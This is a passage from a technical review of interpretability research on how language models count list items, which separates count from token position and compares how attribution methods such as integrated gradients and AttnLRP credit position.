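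| Commas in mixed lists: next place | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A comma is a convenient place for this information because it is the same token every time, whatever the fruit.

To test whether the model uses the commas, Hasani and colleagues replaced its activity at every comma in a list with its activity at the first comma. The probability of the correct answer fell by 0.75 for lists of identical items and by 0.97 for mixed lists. We would expect the larger drop in mixed lists if the items there carry little information. The drop for identical items varied widely between cases, which suggests that the model can sometimes rely on the repeated items instead of the commas.

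Removing the commas between identical items affected the two models differently. With the question after the list, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose slightly to 97%, while Llama 3's fell from 94% to 19%. Replacing some of the commas with other symbols reduced Qwen's accuracy to 8%, although the items were unchanged and, if each symbol is one token, so were their positions. Qwen can count without commas but seems to need a regular pattern. A model that only read token positions or only tallied fruit would not have failed in this way.

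### Limits of the running count

A model that counts by passing a running total from item to item should eventually run out of layers, because each addition takes another layer. Hasani and colleagues looked for this limit by copying only the first $L$ layers of an item's activity into CountScope. The smallest counts became readable at around layer 5 and a count of 9 at around layer 16, so each additional item took about 1.4 layers. At that rate, Qwen's 28 layers would be enough for about 18 items.

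This estimate fits the accuracy that Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) measured on longer lists of identical items in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, it was right on 38% of lists with 11 to 20 items and 13% of those with 21 to 30. Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, was right on 70% of lists with 21 to 30 items. However, larger models differ in much more than depth. GPT-4o was also right on 56% of lists with 71 to 80 items, which would take more than 100 layers at 1.4 layers per item. The strongest models therefore probably don't pass the count along one item at a time. In theory they don't have to, since even a single wide layer can count with a length signal, as discussed earlier.

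Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), propose a different limit. They suggest that models have a finite set of count-like states, rather like fingers to count on, and guess once these run out. They tested 126 model variants on lists of identical symbols and found that the models usually counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, jumped from exact answers to numbers such as 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Dai and Fan argue that the errors would have grown gradually if the models had only been estimating the length.

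Dai and Fan's internal evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B, which made its first error at 27 items. Up to that point, a direction in the model's activations followed the count almost exactly, but beyond it the relation broke down. They also replaced the activations at all the items with those from a list of a different length, stretched or shrunk to fit. This changed the answer most around layer 31, whereas replacing only the final token's activations changed it from about layer 51. In Gemma, too, the items seem to carry the count through the middle layers before it moves to the final token, where the model writes its answer.

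However, the abrupt failure doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the model. In Dai and Fan's test, Gemma 3 27B repeatedly gave answers such as 60 and 100 after its first errors. On the fruit lists, its average error was 1.0 for 31 to 40 items and 4.9 for 41 to 50, whereas answers of 60 or more would have been at least 10 too high. Its errors on fruit therefore grew fairly gradually, as we would expect from an increasingly imprecise count.

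Models also fail in different ways. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models identical prompts with lists of 3 to 15 different items. Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of 10 common words but on only 5% of those with 11, and it often gave an even number for an odd length. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low, while OLMo 2 32B's errors clustered on a few middle-sized numbers. Qwen did better on 12 items than on 11, which running out of layers or states wouldn't explain.

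When these models answered incorrectly, a probe could still recover the true count in 85–96% of cases. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the errors arise late in the network, when the model turns the count into an answer. This is plausible for Qwen2.5-32B, where the correct digit gains probability in the middle layers and then loses it. The probe results alone are weaker evidence, because lists with more items usually have more tokens, so the probe may be detecting length instead of count.

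Ait Hou and colleagues also found that every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. Having more tokens doesn't by itself make a list harder to count. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may more than offset any difficulty from their length.

### Splitting a list into parts

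If the running count is reliable only for short lists, a long list should be easier to count in parts. In a 2026 study, Hasani and colleagues tested this by dividing lists of identical items with vertical bars. The model had to write down the count for each part and then add the counts. The researchers call this a System-2 strategy, after the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

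| Model | Items | Whole list, direct | Whole list, with steps | Split list, direct | Split list, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–30 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49 | 34 | 5 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70 | 50 | 5 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

For most models, neither the bars nor the written steps helped alone, and the bars often made direct answers worse. CountScope suggests a reason. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count restarts after each bar, so no item carries the total. A model that reports the largest number it finds would give the size of the largest part. This accounts for 44% of Llama 3's errors on split lists of 11 to 30 items, but only 13% of Qwen's, so it can't be the whole explanation.

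When Qwen writes the count for one part of a list, it attends mainly to that part's last item and last comma. Erasing the activity there made the correct partial count much less likely. Head 13 in layer 22 contributed most to the partial counts, and head 1 in the same layer contributed most to the final sum.

Hasani and colleagues also swapped the activity behind one partial count between two responses, without changing the written text. In their example, the partial counts are 7, 4 and 8 in one response and 5, 6 and 3 in the other. Swapping the activity behind the second count changes the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12. The model therefore adds the numbers encoded in its internal activity at the partial-count tokens, even when the written numbers are different.

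In principle, the strategy works for a list of any length, but one wrong partial count usually makes the total wrong. Qwen got the right total for only 24% of split lists with 41 to 50 items. These lists have about six parts, so if errors in different parts are independent and the addition is correct, Qwen counts each part correctly about 79% of the time. Most of the errors came from the partial counts, even though each part had only six to nine items.

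### Counting in writing

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them count step by step without bars in the list. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how written reasoning changes the counting mechanism. They scattered up to 20 short records, each about a different city, through a long text and asked models to count them. They compared direct answers with written reasoning in 12 groups of models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. When models answered directly, even in texts of only 1,000 tokens, median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

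When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answer directly, some heads attend from the token before the answer to most of the records at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. Disabling these heads changed the count by 55% in Qwen and 25% in Gemma, compared with 4% and 6% for random heads in the same layers. Broad retrieval resembles how the small transformers gathered information from a whole sequence in one step.

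When the models reason in writing, they list the records one by one, and some attention heads attend mainly to the next record at each step (targeted retrieval). Disabling these heads increased the rate of failure to list the correct next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. The models no longer need the original records when they give the final count. Erasing the models' activity for those records left accuracy unchanged at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma, whereas erasing their activity for the written list reduced it to 1% and 15%.

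Shan and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could identify the number of records so far from Qwen3-8B's activity at each record. In texts with ten records, the classifier was correct 46% of the time at records in the original text and 98% of the time at items in the written list. But for this comparison, they selected reasoning in which the model had numbered the items, so some of the improvement could come from the written numbers.

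One patching experiment avoided this problem by using written lists without numbers. The researchers replaced the model's activity at one item with its activity at the next, then let the model continue writing. It usually skipped a record, as if it had already listed one more (24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma), and then almost always continued from the new place. This shows that the activity guides what the model lists next. But the copied activity also contains information about the city, and as Shan and colleagues note, the experiment doesn't separate that information from a count. The model could be looking for the record that follows a particular city, without counting.

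Direct answers may fail even when the items arrive one at a time. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) presented one letter per conversation turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often.

 

They tested seven recent models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. A model could solve this task by keeping a running difference between the two counts, which would give every letter the same weight. When the models answered directly, their answers depended mostly on the last few letters and were about as poor as uninformed guesses. The counter that Hasani and colleagues found for short lists of one fruit doesn't seem to extend to 40 letters and two competing counts.

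Written reasoning made the weights nearly even. However, the final step still attended mostly to the first and last letters, so the improvement must have come from the earlier reasoning, where the models went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts. This reasoning got longer as the number of letters increased. Playing ten games with feedback didn't teach the models to count directly, and their answers got worse while their confidence rose.

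These gains contrast with Dai and Fan's finding that reasoning barely helps models count further. One likely reason is that Shan and colleagues' records were all different, so a model could find the next one by its content. In a list of identical apples, only position distinguishes one apple from the next, so a model that loses its place may skip or repeat items. Vertical bars would help by providing landmarks. However, none of these studies directly compared written reasoning on the two kinds of list.

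### Finding an item by its place

To find the third item in a list, a model needs each item's place in the list but not the total number of items. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda describes an informal experiment, done in a few hours, that looked for information about place in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. He tested whether a probe could identify which of the seven words a token belonged to from the activations after layer 3.

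The probe could often distinguish the second word from the third even when both ended at the same token index, so it wasn't using only the absolute index. It did much worse on later words. Nanda didn't balance the absolute positions across the seven words, so they could still have improved the probe's accuracy. Nanda also didn't test whether the model uses the information the probe detected.

Nanda guesses that the mechanism is a head that attends strongly to a landmark, such as a full stop, and weakly to each token that begins with a space. Each new word would then increase the share of attention on the space-initial tokens by less than the word before. Such a head would identify the third word of a sentence much more reliably than the ninety-eighth word of a text. In Qwen, the count restarts with each new fruit, which also suggests that models measure from nearby landmarks.

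In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether models use an item's position to retrieve whatever is paired with it. One of their prompts reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asks what Tim loves. A model could find the answer by position (the fourth pair), by looking up the name Tim, or through a direct pointer to "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

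Researchers tested whether the activity at the last token carries a place in the list, a name or a pointer to the answer. They took this activity from a second prompt, which asks about Ann and says in its second pair that she loves pie. They then copied it into the first prompt just before the model retrieves its answer. If the activity carries a place, the model should answer "jam", from the first prompt's second pair. If it carries Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", which is paired with Ann in the first prompt. If it carries a pointer to the answer, the model should answer "pie".

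All nine models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, combined the three mechanisms. When Gemma 2 2B was given 20 groups of items, its answers depended almost entirely on place at the beginning and end of the list, but place accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the indicated place, so place located the right group approximately. Names and pointers located it more precisely.

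Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a formula that combines all three mechanisms and represents place as a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list. Its predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only the exact place reached 0.44, less than the 0.50 from assigning every group the same probability. Leaving place out of the combined formula lowered the similarity to about 0.67, so the model uses place, but not precisely enough to rely on it alone.

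The model's measure of place becomes less precise after the start of the list, then more precise again towards the end. This suggests that the model also uses distance from the end, since precision should fall steadily if it used only distance from the start. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, information about place almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. The filler didn't change the order of the groups, so the model's information about an item's place also depends on how many tokens separate the item from the question.

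## Telling a count apart from a position

Much of the evidence that language models count comes from probes, which can't separate a count from a position when all the items in a list are identical. Suppose a prompt contains $n$ copies of "apple", each one token long, and 40 other tokens that never change. If the numbering starts at 1, the last token has the index $n+40$. A probe that reads this index and subtracts 40 gets every count right, with an $R^2$ of 1, even if the model hasn't counted any apples.

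The model doesn't need to represent the index. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the prompt gives the start token a share of $1/(n+40)$, which falls from 0.0233 to 0.0182 over these lists. This share is nearly linear in $n$ over this range, so a linear fit predicts $n$ from it with an $R^2$ of about 0.995. A causal transformer can compute this share in its first layer, so a probe could score above 0.99 from the first layer onward whether or not the model keeps a count.

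To remove the correlation between count and position, an experimenter has to vary them separately. The table shows how well a linear fit could predict the number of apples from position alone. The calculation assumes that every word is one token and that each number of apples appears equally often with each number of other words.

| Prompt | $R^2$ from the last token's index | $R^2$ from the length of the list |
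|---|---|---|
| 3–15 apples | 1 | 1 |
| 0–12 filler words, then 3–15 apples | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3–15 apples mixed with 0–12 bananas | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 words, of which 3–15 are apples | 0 | 0 |

Adding filler words before the list makes the last token's index a worse predictor of the count, but a model could still appear to count by measuring distance from the start of the list. Mixing in bananas weakens both predictors. Fixing the length at 15 words removes both, but then the share of apples gives their number, as in the ten-token sequences that Behrens and colleagues used. Varying the numbers of apples and bananas independently is therefore safer.

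### Probes on repeated words

Venkatesh's 13 prompts match the first row of the table, and the probes read the model's activity at the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes' $R^2$ was −0.17 at the embedding and above 0.99 at every later layer, so Venkatesh concludes that the count emerges during the model's computation.

A position signal would follow the same pattern. The last token is the same in all 13 prompts, and rotary encoding adds nothing to the embeddings, so the probe's inputs are identical at that stage. Venkatesh tested the probe on each prompt after fitting it to the other 12. With identical inputs, the probe predicts the average of the other 12 counts, which gives an $R^2$ of $1-(13/12)^2$, or −0.17.

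Venkatesh also probed lists of 3 to 13 different words. Around layers 8 to 11, the probe's average error was 0.29 to 0.52 for these lists and 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words. Llama-3.2-1B gives the right answer for ten different words but answers 8 for ten apples, so Venkatesh argues that the model encodes the count more clearly when it answers wrongly. But the count equals the list's length in both cases, and a probe for position would probably also be more accurate when the words don't vary.

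The probes had no control for length. A simple control would be to apply the probe trained on plain lists to the list of nine apples and a banana. A result near 9 would suggest a count of apples, and a result near 10 would suggest length.

To find where the wrong answer arises, Venkatesh used the logit lens, which passes intermediate activity through the model's output layer to see which answer scores highest. For ten apples, the leading number in Llama-3.2-1B is 12 before the feed-forward step in layer 14 of 16, and 8 after it. The step does seem to write the 8, but the number it replaces is 12 for every list tested from 8 to 15 items, so the output layer would have read the wrong count from the earlier activity in most cases. That makes it hard to describe the step as overwriting a correct count, as Venkatesh does.

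Venkatesh then disabled the feed-forward step by setting its output to zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the corresponding step is in layer 26 of 28, and replacing its output with its average over lists of different words worked better than zeroing it.

| Correct count | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, unchanged | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1B model, step zeroed | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
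| 3B model, step averaged | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Zeroing the step in the 1B model never corrected a wrong answer, and it made the one right answer wrong. But the 3B model's answers came within one of the correct number for every list. This result is better evidence than the probes because it shows that the 3B model has a signal it can use to answer, though that signal could be either a count or a length.

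Another of Venkatesh's tests shows that misjudged length doesn't fully explain the 1B model's errors. The model correctly answered 10 when the repeated item was the digit 1 or 0 instead of a word. If each item is one token, the positions are the same in both lists, so the model's answer of 8 for the word list must depend on what the tokens are.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) separates count from length much better. Its 4,320 prompts ask how many cats a passage mentions, and they combine six counts from 1 to 12 with four passage lengths, three levels of distracting animals and three spacings. Every count occurs equally often at every length, so passage length doesn't predict the count. In Qwen3-8B, probes still reached an $R^2$ of 0.997.

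But these probes read the average activity over all mentions of the animal, so Garcia had already picked out the items to count. The average can also create a count that no single token carries. Suppose the model marks only the first cat as new. Averaged over $N$ cats, this mark has a weight of $1/N$, like the start token's share of attention. For Garcia's six counts, a linear fit to $1/N$ alone would give an $R^2$ of about 0.61. This effect doesn't explain the full result, but some of the score could come from the averaging.

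### Word length and painted area

In letter counting, word length can substitute for a count, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* trained a separate linear classifier for each letter, using up to 1,000 words for each count and no word in both the training and test sets. At the last token of the word, the classifiers were over 80% accurate in most layers of every model.

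The researchers balanced the counts but don't report matching the words for length. Length alone probably couldn't produce such high accuracy, because words of the same length vary considerably in how often they contain a given letter. "Banana" has three a's, two n's and one b, so its length alone can't determine all three counts. Training the same classifiers on only word length would show how much length contributes.

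One of their patching experiments controls for word length completely by comparing prompts with the same word but different answers, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is". Copying activity between these prompts can't transfer a difference in length. The information moved from the letter and the word to later tokens from the middle layers onward, but no attention head seemed to specialise in carrying it. The copied activity may carry the letter's identity instead of its count, especially at the letter's own token.

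The models were about as accurate as random guessing among three answers, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1. The researchers argue that late layers suppress the correct count. Their main evidence is that when the model answers wrongly, the wrong answer pulls ahead of the right one near the end of the network. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected only errors, so the wrong answer has to be ahead by the last layer. Its lead will also tend to appear late if earlier layers give little probability to any digit.

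In images, the area that objects cover can substitute for a count. For *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) made four sets of 1,170 images with one to nine objects on a white background. All the images are the same size, so the number of tokens probably doesn't reveal the count. But the objects also have a fixed size, so nine of them cover about nine times as much of the image as one. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the covered area. Shrinking the objects as their number increases would keep that area constant.

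Most of the probes scored above 80% on the correct count across four vision-language models. To test whether the model uses what a probe detects, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activity of InternVL2-1B. Their classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ for each count $c$. If the correct answer is $y$ and the model's answer is $\hat y$, they push the activity along

$$\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert}.$$

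For an image with seven objects that the model counted as five, this pushes the activity away from 5 and towards 7. On images with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. Pushes in random directions didn't help, and strong ones lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that the probe's directions can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the model already had the correct count, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction. The directions could also represent covered area and still help, if the model uses area to estimate the count.

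### Why crowding doesn't settle the question

Models often fail on large counts, and the geometry of their activity may help explain why. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that, in two models with about 30 billion parameters each, the average activity for neighbouring large counts was 3–6 times closer together than for neighbouring small counts. A linear probe could still recover the count when the model answered wrongly. Suppressing some late feed-forward steps improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20%, without reducing accuracy on small ones.

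We would expect this crowding from either a count or a position. The difference between $1/n$ and $1/(n+1)$ is roughly $1/n^2$, so doubling $n$ brings neighbouring values about four times closer together. A factor of 3–6 would arise if the large values of $n$ were about 1.7–2.4 times the small ones, whether $n$ is the number of apples or the number of tokens. However, Bai and Mehrotra also found that large counts vary along more dimensions, which a $1/n$ signal doesn't explain.

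Shan and colleagues found even stronger crowding when Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B counted records in a long text without written reasoning. Just before the answer, the average activity for neighbouring counts was about 18 times closer together for counts from 8 to 10 than for counts from 1 to 3 in Qwen, and about 9 times closer in Gemma. A signal of $1/(c+1)$, the share of attention the start token gets when a head splits its attention equally between that token and $c$ items, would give a factor of about 13.

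The texts were all about 10,000 tokens long, so total length can't explain the crowding. But each text had ten possible places for a record, and Shan and colleagues filled the first $N$ of them. The last record therefore came later in texts with more records, and its position could have contributed to the signal.

Crowding should also produce answers close to the correct number. Dai and Fan found small errors of up to five items, but they also found that some models' answers differed from the correct count by a nearly constant amount, often around 100 or 50. A model that confused neighbouring counts or positions would be unlikely to miss by such round amounts.

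### Position in written reasoning

Written reasoning creates its own link between count and position, because each item the model lists lengthens the text. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this in an experiment where a small transformer learned to copy out each occurrence of three target characters before giving the total. Each occurrence adds two tokens, the character and a separator, so the number of items listed so far increases in step with both the length of the reasoning and the token's position. They give a similar warning about the lists that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B write.

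A probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether a model can count. After 200 training steps, a probe could identify the number of items so far 73.7% of the time when the researchers supplied correct lists. At step 400, the model still gave the right total only 12% of the time when it wrote its own lists. By the end of training, the model was right 95% of the time, but the probe's accuracy had fallen to 31.4%. Shan and colleagues suggest that the probe's early success may have come from the regular structure of the lists.

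### Experiments that can separate them

Published studies have used several designs that separate a count from at least some kinds of position.

| Design | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Start the count at different places in the text | Gurnee and colleagues; Hasani and colleagues; Garcia |
| Insert tokens that don't count | Grant and colleagues; Garcia |
| Keep the length fixed and vary the count | Behrens and colleagues; Golkar and colleagues; *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*; Shan and colleagues |
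| Change the position numbers but not the text | Chang and Bisk |
| Transplant activity from a different count | Hasani and colleagues; Shan and colleagues |

Ordinary text with line breaks shifts the start of the count automatically, because each line starts at a different token index. The lists with groups of different fruit that Hasani and colleagues used also shift it. The results from both rule out a count based only on the absolute index, but not one based on distance from the most recent landmark.

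Irregular filler tokens separate count from position much better than regular ones such as commas. With regular fillers, the count can be calculated exactly from the position. Grant and colleagues prevented this by scattering void tokens at random.

Items with several words have a similar effect, as long as they vary in length. Ait Hou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B lists of such items. When the number of items was even, 65–78% of the model's answers matched that number and at most 12.5% matched the number of words. When it was odd, the model again favoured even answers, and 85% of its answers for 11 items were 12. The model wasn't simply counting words, but its answers for odd numbers show that it wasn't counting items exactly either.

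The most convincing way to keep the length fixed is to ask different questions about the same text. Shan and colleagues gave models passages with ten records, some about cities and the rest about flowers, and asked for the number of one kind. A passage with three cities therefore has two correct answers, 3 and 7, depending on the question, and neither the total number of records nor the passage length gives the answer. With written reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right 96% of the time and Gemma-4-E4B 62%. Without it, both were right about a third of the time. Qwen can therefore count selected items when it reasons in writing, but this result doesn't identify the internal signal it uses.

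One way to tell a count from a position is to change only the position numbers. Chang and Bisk did this during training by starting the numbering at a random integer. That shift would have no effect on a model that uses only rotary encoding, so an experimenter would have to stretch the gaps instead, for example by numbering ten apples 2, 4, 6, ..., 20. The causal mask would still let the last apple attend to the same tokens. A model that measured rotary distance would probably answer too high, while one that tallied apples should still answer 10. The unfamiliar spacing could also disrupt the model in other ways, so the direction of the error would be more informative than a drop in accuracy.

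As discussed earlier, absolute position can't explain the results of the continued-counting experiment by Hasani and colleagues. Shan and colleagues copied activity from one item in a written list to the item before it, which usually made the model skip a record. To control for absolute position, they deleted filler text from the original passage so that both items had the same index.

They also tried the reverse, copying an item's activity to the item after it. Qwen then repeated a record it had already listed in 29 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 22 of 30. After the repeated record, Gemma usually continued in the right order (18 of 22 trials), but Qwen rarely did (5 of 29). The copied activity could still encode a place in the written list, because matching the absolute index doesn't match the distance from the start of that list.

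Combining a transplant with a mixed list could separate place from count. Suppose a source list has five apples and three bananas in irregular order and ends with an apple. That apple is the eighth item and the fifth apple. An experimenter could copy the activity of the last few items into a list of apples and decode the value at the next apple. A value of 9 would suggest that the model continues from the place in the list, and 6 would suggest that it continues from the count of apples.

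## What token-only relevance scores leave out

The experiments in the previous section need specially designed prompts. A heatmap takes much less work, because an attribution method can score the tokens of any prompt, often with a single backward pass. But most of these methods give each token one score and don't score its position. Whether this leaves something out depends on how the method calculates its scores and on what the reader wants to learn from them.

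### Gradients and baselines

Let $f$ be the model's score for its answer. Gradient times input gives token $i$ the relevance

$$R_i=e_i\cdot g_i,\qquad g_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

Learned and sinusoidal encodings add a vector $p_i$ to the token embedding $e_i$, so the network receives $e_i+p_i$. A small change to either vector has the same effect, so both have the same gradient $g_i$, and the position's relevance would be $p_i\cdot g_i$. Multiplying the gradient by $e_i$ omits this amount, while multiplying it by $e_i+p_i$ adds it to the token's relevance, so the reader can't tell the two apart.

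Rotary encoding and ALiBi don't add a positional vector at the input, so there is no such vector to multiply by the gradient. The gradient passes through the rotations or distance penalties as it does through any other fixed part of the network. These operations can change how much relevance each token receives, but they receive no relevance score of their own.

A gradient describes only small changes to the input. Integrated gradients covers larger ones by moving gradually from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averaging the gradients along the way:

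$$R_i=(x_i-x_i')\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so only differences from the baseline can get credit. Suppose the baseline replaces every word with a padding token but keeps the position vectors. Then $p_i$ is in both $x_i$ and $x_i'$, so it cancels and position gets no credit. If the baseline is all zeros, $p_i$ remains in the difference, and its credit again merges with the token's.

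The baseline has as many vectors as the input, so if a model's output depended only on the length of the text, the output would stay the same along the path from baseline to input. Every token would then score zero.

### Removing a token

A more direct method is to remove a token and measure how much the output falls. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use these leave-one-out scores as the standard for judging faster methods. But there are several ways to remove a token, and they affect position differently:

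| Way of removing a token | Tokens left to attend to | Position numbers of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it from the text | One fewer | One lower |
| Hide it with the attention mask | One fewer | Unchanged |
| Replace it with another token or a vector of zeros | The same number | Unchanged |

You et al. hide tokens with the attention mask instead of deleting them. In a model with learned position encodings, deleting a token would give every later token a different position vector, so the score would combine the effect of losing that token with the effect of moving the text after it.

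Rotary encoding reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) uses rotary embeddings to measure how similar a masked prompt is to the original, because shifts in token index affect them less than they affect absolute encodings. However, deleting a token still brings the tokens on either side of the gap one place closer to each other, though distances between tokens on the same side don't change.

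### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a sharing rule for each type of layer, designed to conserve the total, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iW_{ij}$, the usual choice is the epsilon rule,

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R(z_j),$$

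where the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to an output whose relevance is 4, they receive 3 and 1. If the layer also adds a fixed bias, the bias takes a share that no input receives.

Attention needs further rules, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply them. Take one coordinate $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$ of a head's output, for a single query. The weight and the value in each product get equal shares:

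$$R(a_j)=R(v_j)=\frac{a_jv_j}{2o}\,R(o).$$

The relevance of the weights then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores $s_j$:

$$R(s_j)=s_j\Big(R(a_j)-a_j\sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

The query and the key each get half of $R(s_j)$. Relevance passes unchanged through normalisation steps and through functions that act on one number at a time.

An earlier method, CP-LRP (conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. It therefore explains what a head copied from each token but not why the head attended there. AttnLRP sends some relevance to the queries and keys, but with rotary encoding this relevance passes straight through the rotation to the tokens, and with ALiBi the distance penalty counts as a constant.

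Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing token embeddings with zeros, starting from either the most or the least relevant token. A good explanation should produce a large gap between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input.

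AttnLRP has since become a common starting point. Bakish and colleagues build their position-aware rules on it, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of it to explain forecasts.

AttnLRP doesn't always do better than other methods, though. You et al. found that in BERT, an older language model, AttnLRP's scores on short film-review excerpts had a correlation of only 0.22 with leave-one-out scores, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

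You et al. also show that relevance scores can add up correctly and still be arbitrary. Their example is the product $2\times3\times4=24$. A network that multiplies 2 by 3 first assigns the three factors relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 by 4 first assigns them 12, 6 and 6. Both sets add up to 24, and the two networks always give the same output.

### When the position vectors' share goes missing

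In the first of three lemmas, Bakish and colleagues prove the point mentioned earlier, that ignoring encodings added at the input violates conservation. Relevance arrives at the sum $e_i+p_i$, and by conservation

$$f=\sum_i R(e_i+p_i)=\sum_i R(e_i)+\sum_i R(p_i).$$

The values on a heatmap that shows only $R(e_i)$ don't add up to the output unless the positions' shares sum to zero. Suppose the token contributes 3 to some coordinate, the position vector contributes 1, and the coordinate's relevance is 2. The epsilon rule gives 1.5 to the token and 0.5 to the position, and the heatmap leaves out the 0.5.

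The lemma is correct, but a program can get around it in two ways. It can report the relevance of the whole sum $e_i+p_i$, which preserves the total but doesn't show how much of it comes from position. It can also treat $p_i$ as a bias, since the vector for position 5 is the same whatever token is there. Achtibat and colleagues regard relevance that goes to a bias as preserved, because a bias works like an extra input that is always 1. On that view the total is preserved, but the heatmap still doesn't show the position's share.

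Bakish and colleagues measured position's share of the relevance in DeiT, a family of image models that cut a picture into patches and add a learned vector for each patch's location. Position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny model, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. These shares are substantial and don't consistently rise or fall with model size.

The percentages may not exactly match the relevance missing from the sum, because Bakish and colleagues keep only positive contributions in their final heatmaps. If they did the same here, the percentages would ignore any negative relevance. The percentages are also weak evidence about counting in text, where position could well have a larger share of the relevance.

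The conservation argument doesn't extend to rotary encoding, which adds no vector whose share of the relevance could be lost. For encodings that act inside attention, Bakish and colleagues prove that their own rules conserve relevance, but the proof assumes that the standard rules already do. If the token scores already add up to the output, any credit for position has to be taken from the tokens. There may be good reasons to do that, but recovering lost relevance isn't one of them. The language models Bakish and colleagues tested are Llama models, which use rotary encoding, so the case for crediting position in these models has to rest on faithfulness.

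### Deleting a word or replacing it

The simplest counter from earlier in the report shows what token scores can leave out. One head spreads its attention evenly over the start token and $n$ apples. The start token has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, so the head outputs $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.20 for four apples.

Deleting an apple raises the output to 0.25. Replacing an apple with a banana leaves it at 0.20, because the banana also has the value 0 and takes up the same share of attention. If the attention scores are all zero, which makes the attention even, the methods described above give these results:

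| Method | Start token | Each apple |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros | 0.20 | 0 |
| CP-LRP | 0.20 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.10 | 0 |
| Replacing the embedding with zeros | 0.20 | 0 |
| Deleting the token | 0.20 | −0.05 |

All the methods except deletion assign all the relevance to the start token. This fully answers whether it matters that the words are apples, because any other fruit would give the same output. But the heatmap doesn't show how the output depends on the length of the list. Deleting all four apples would raise the output from 0.20 to 1, although each of them has a relevance of zero.

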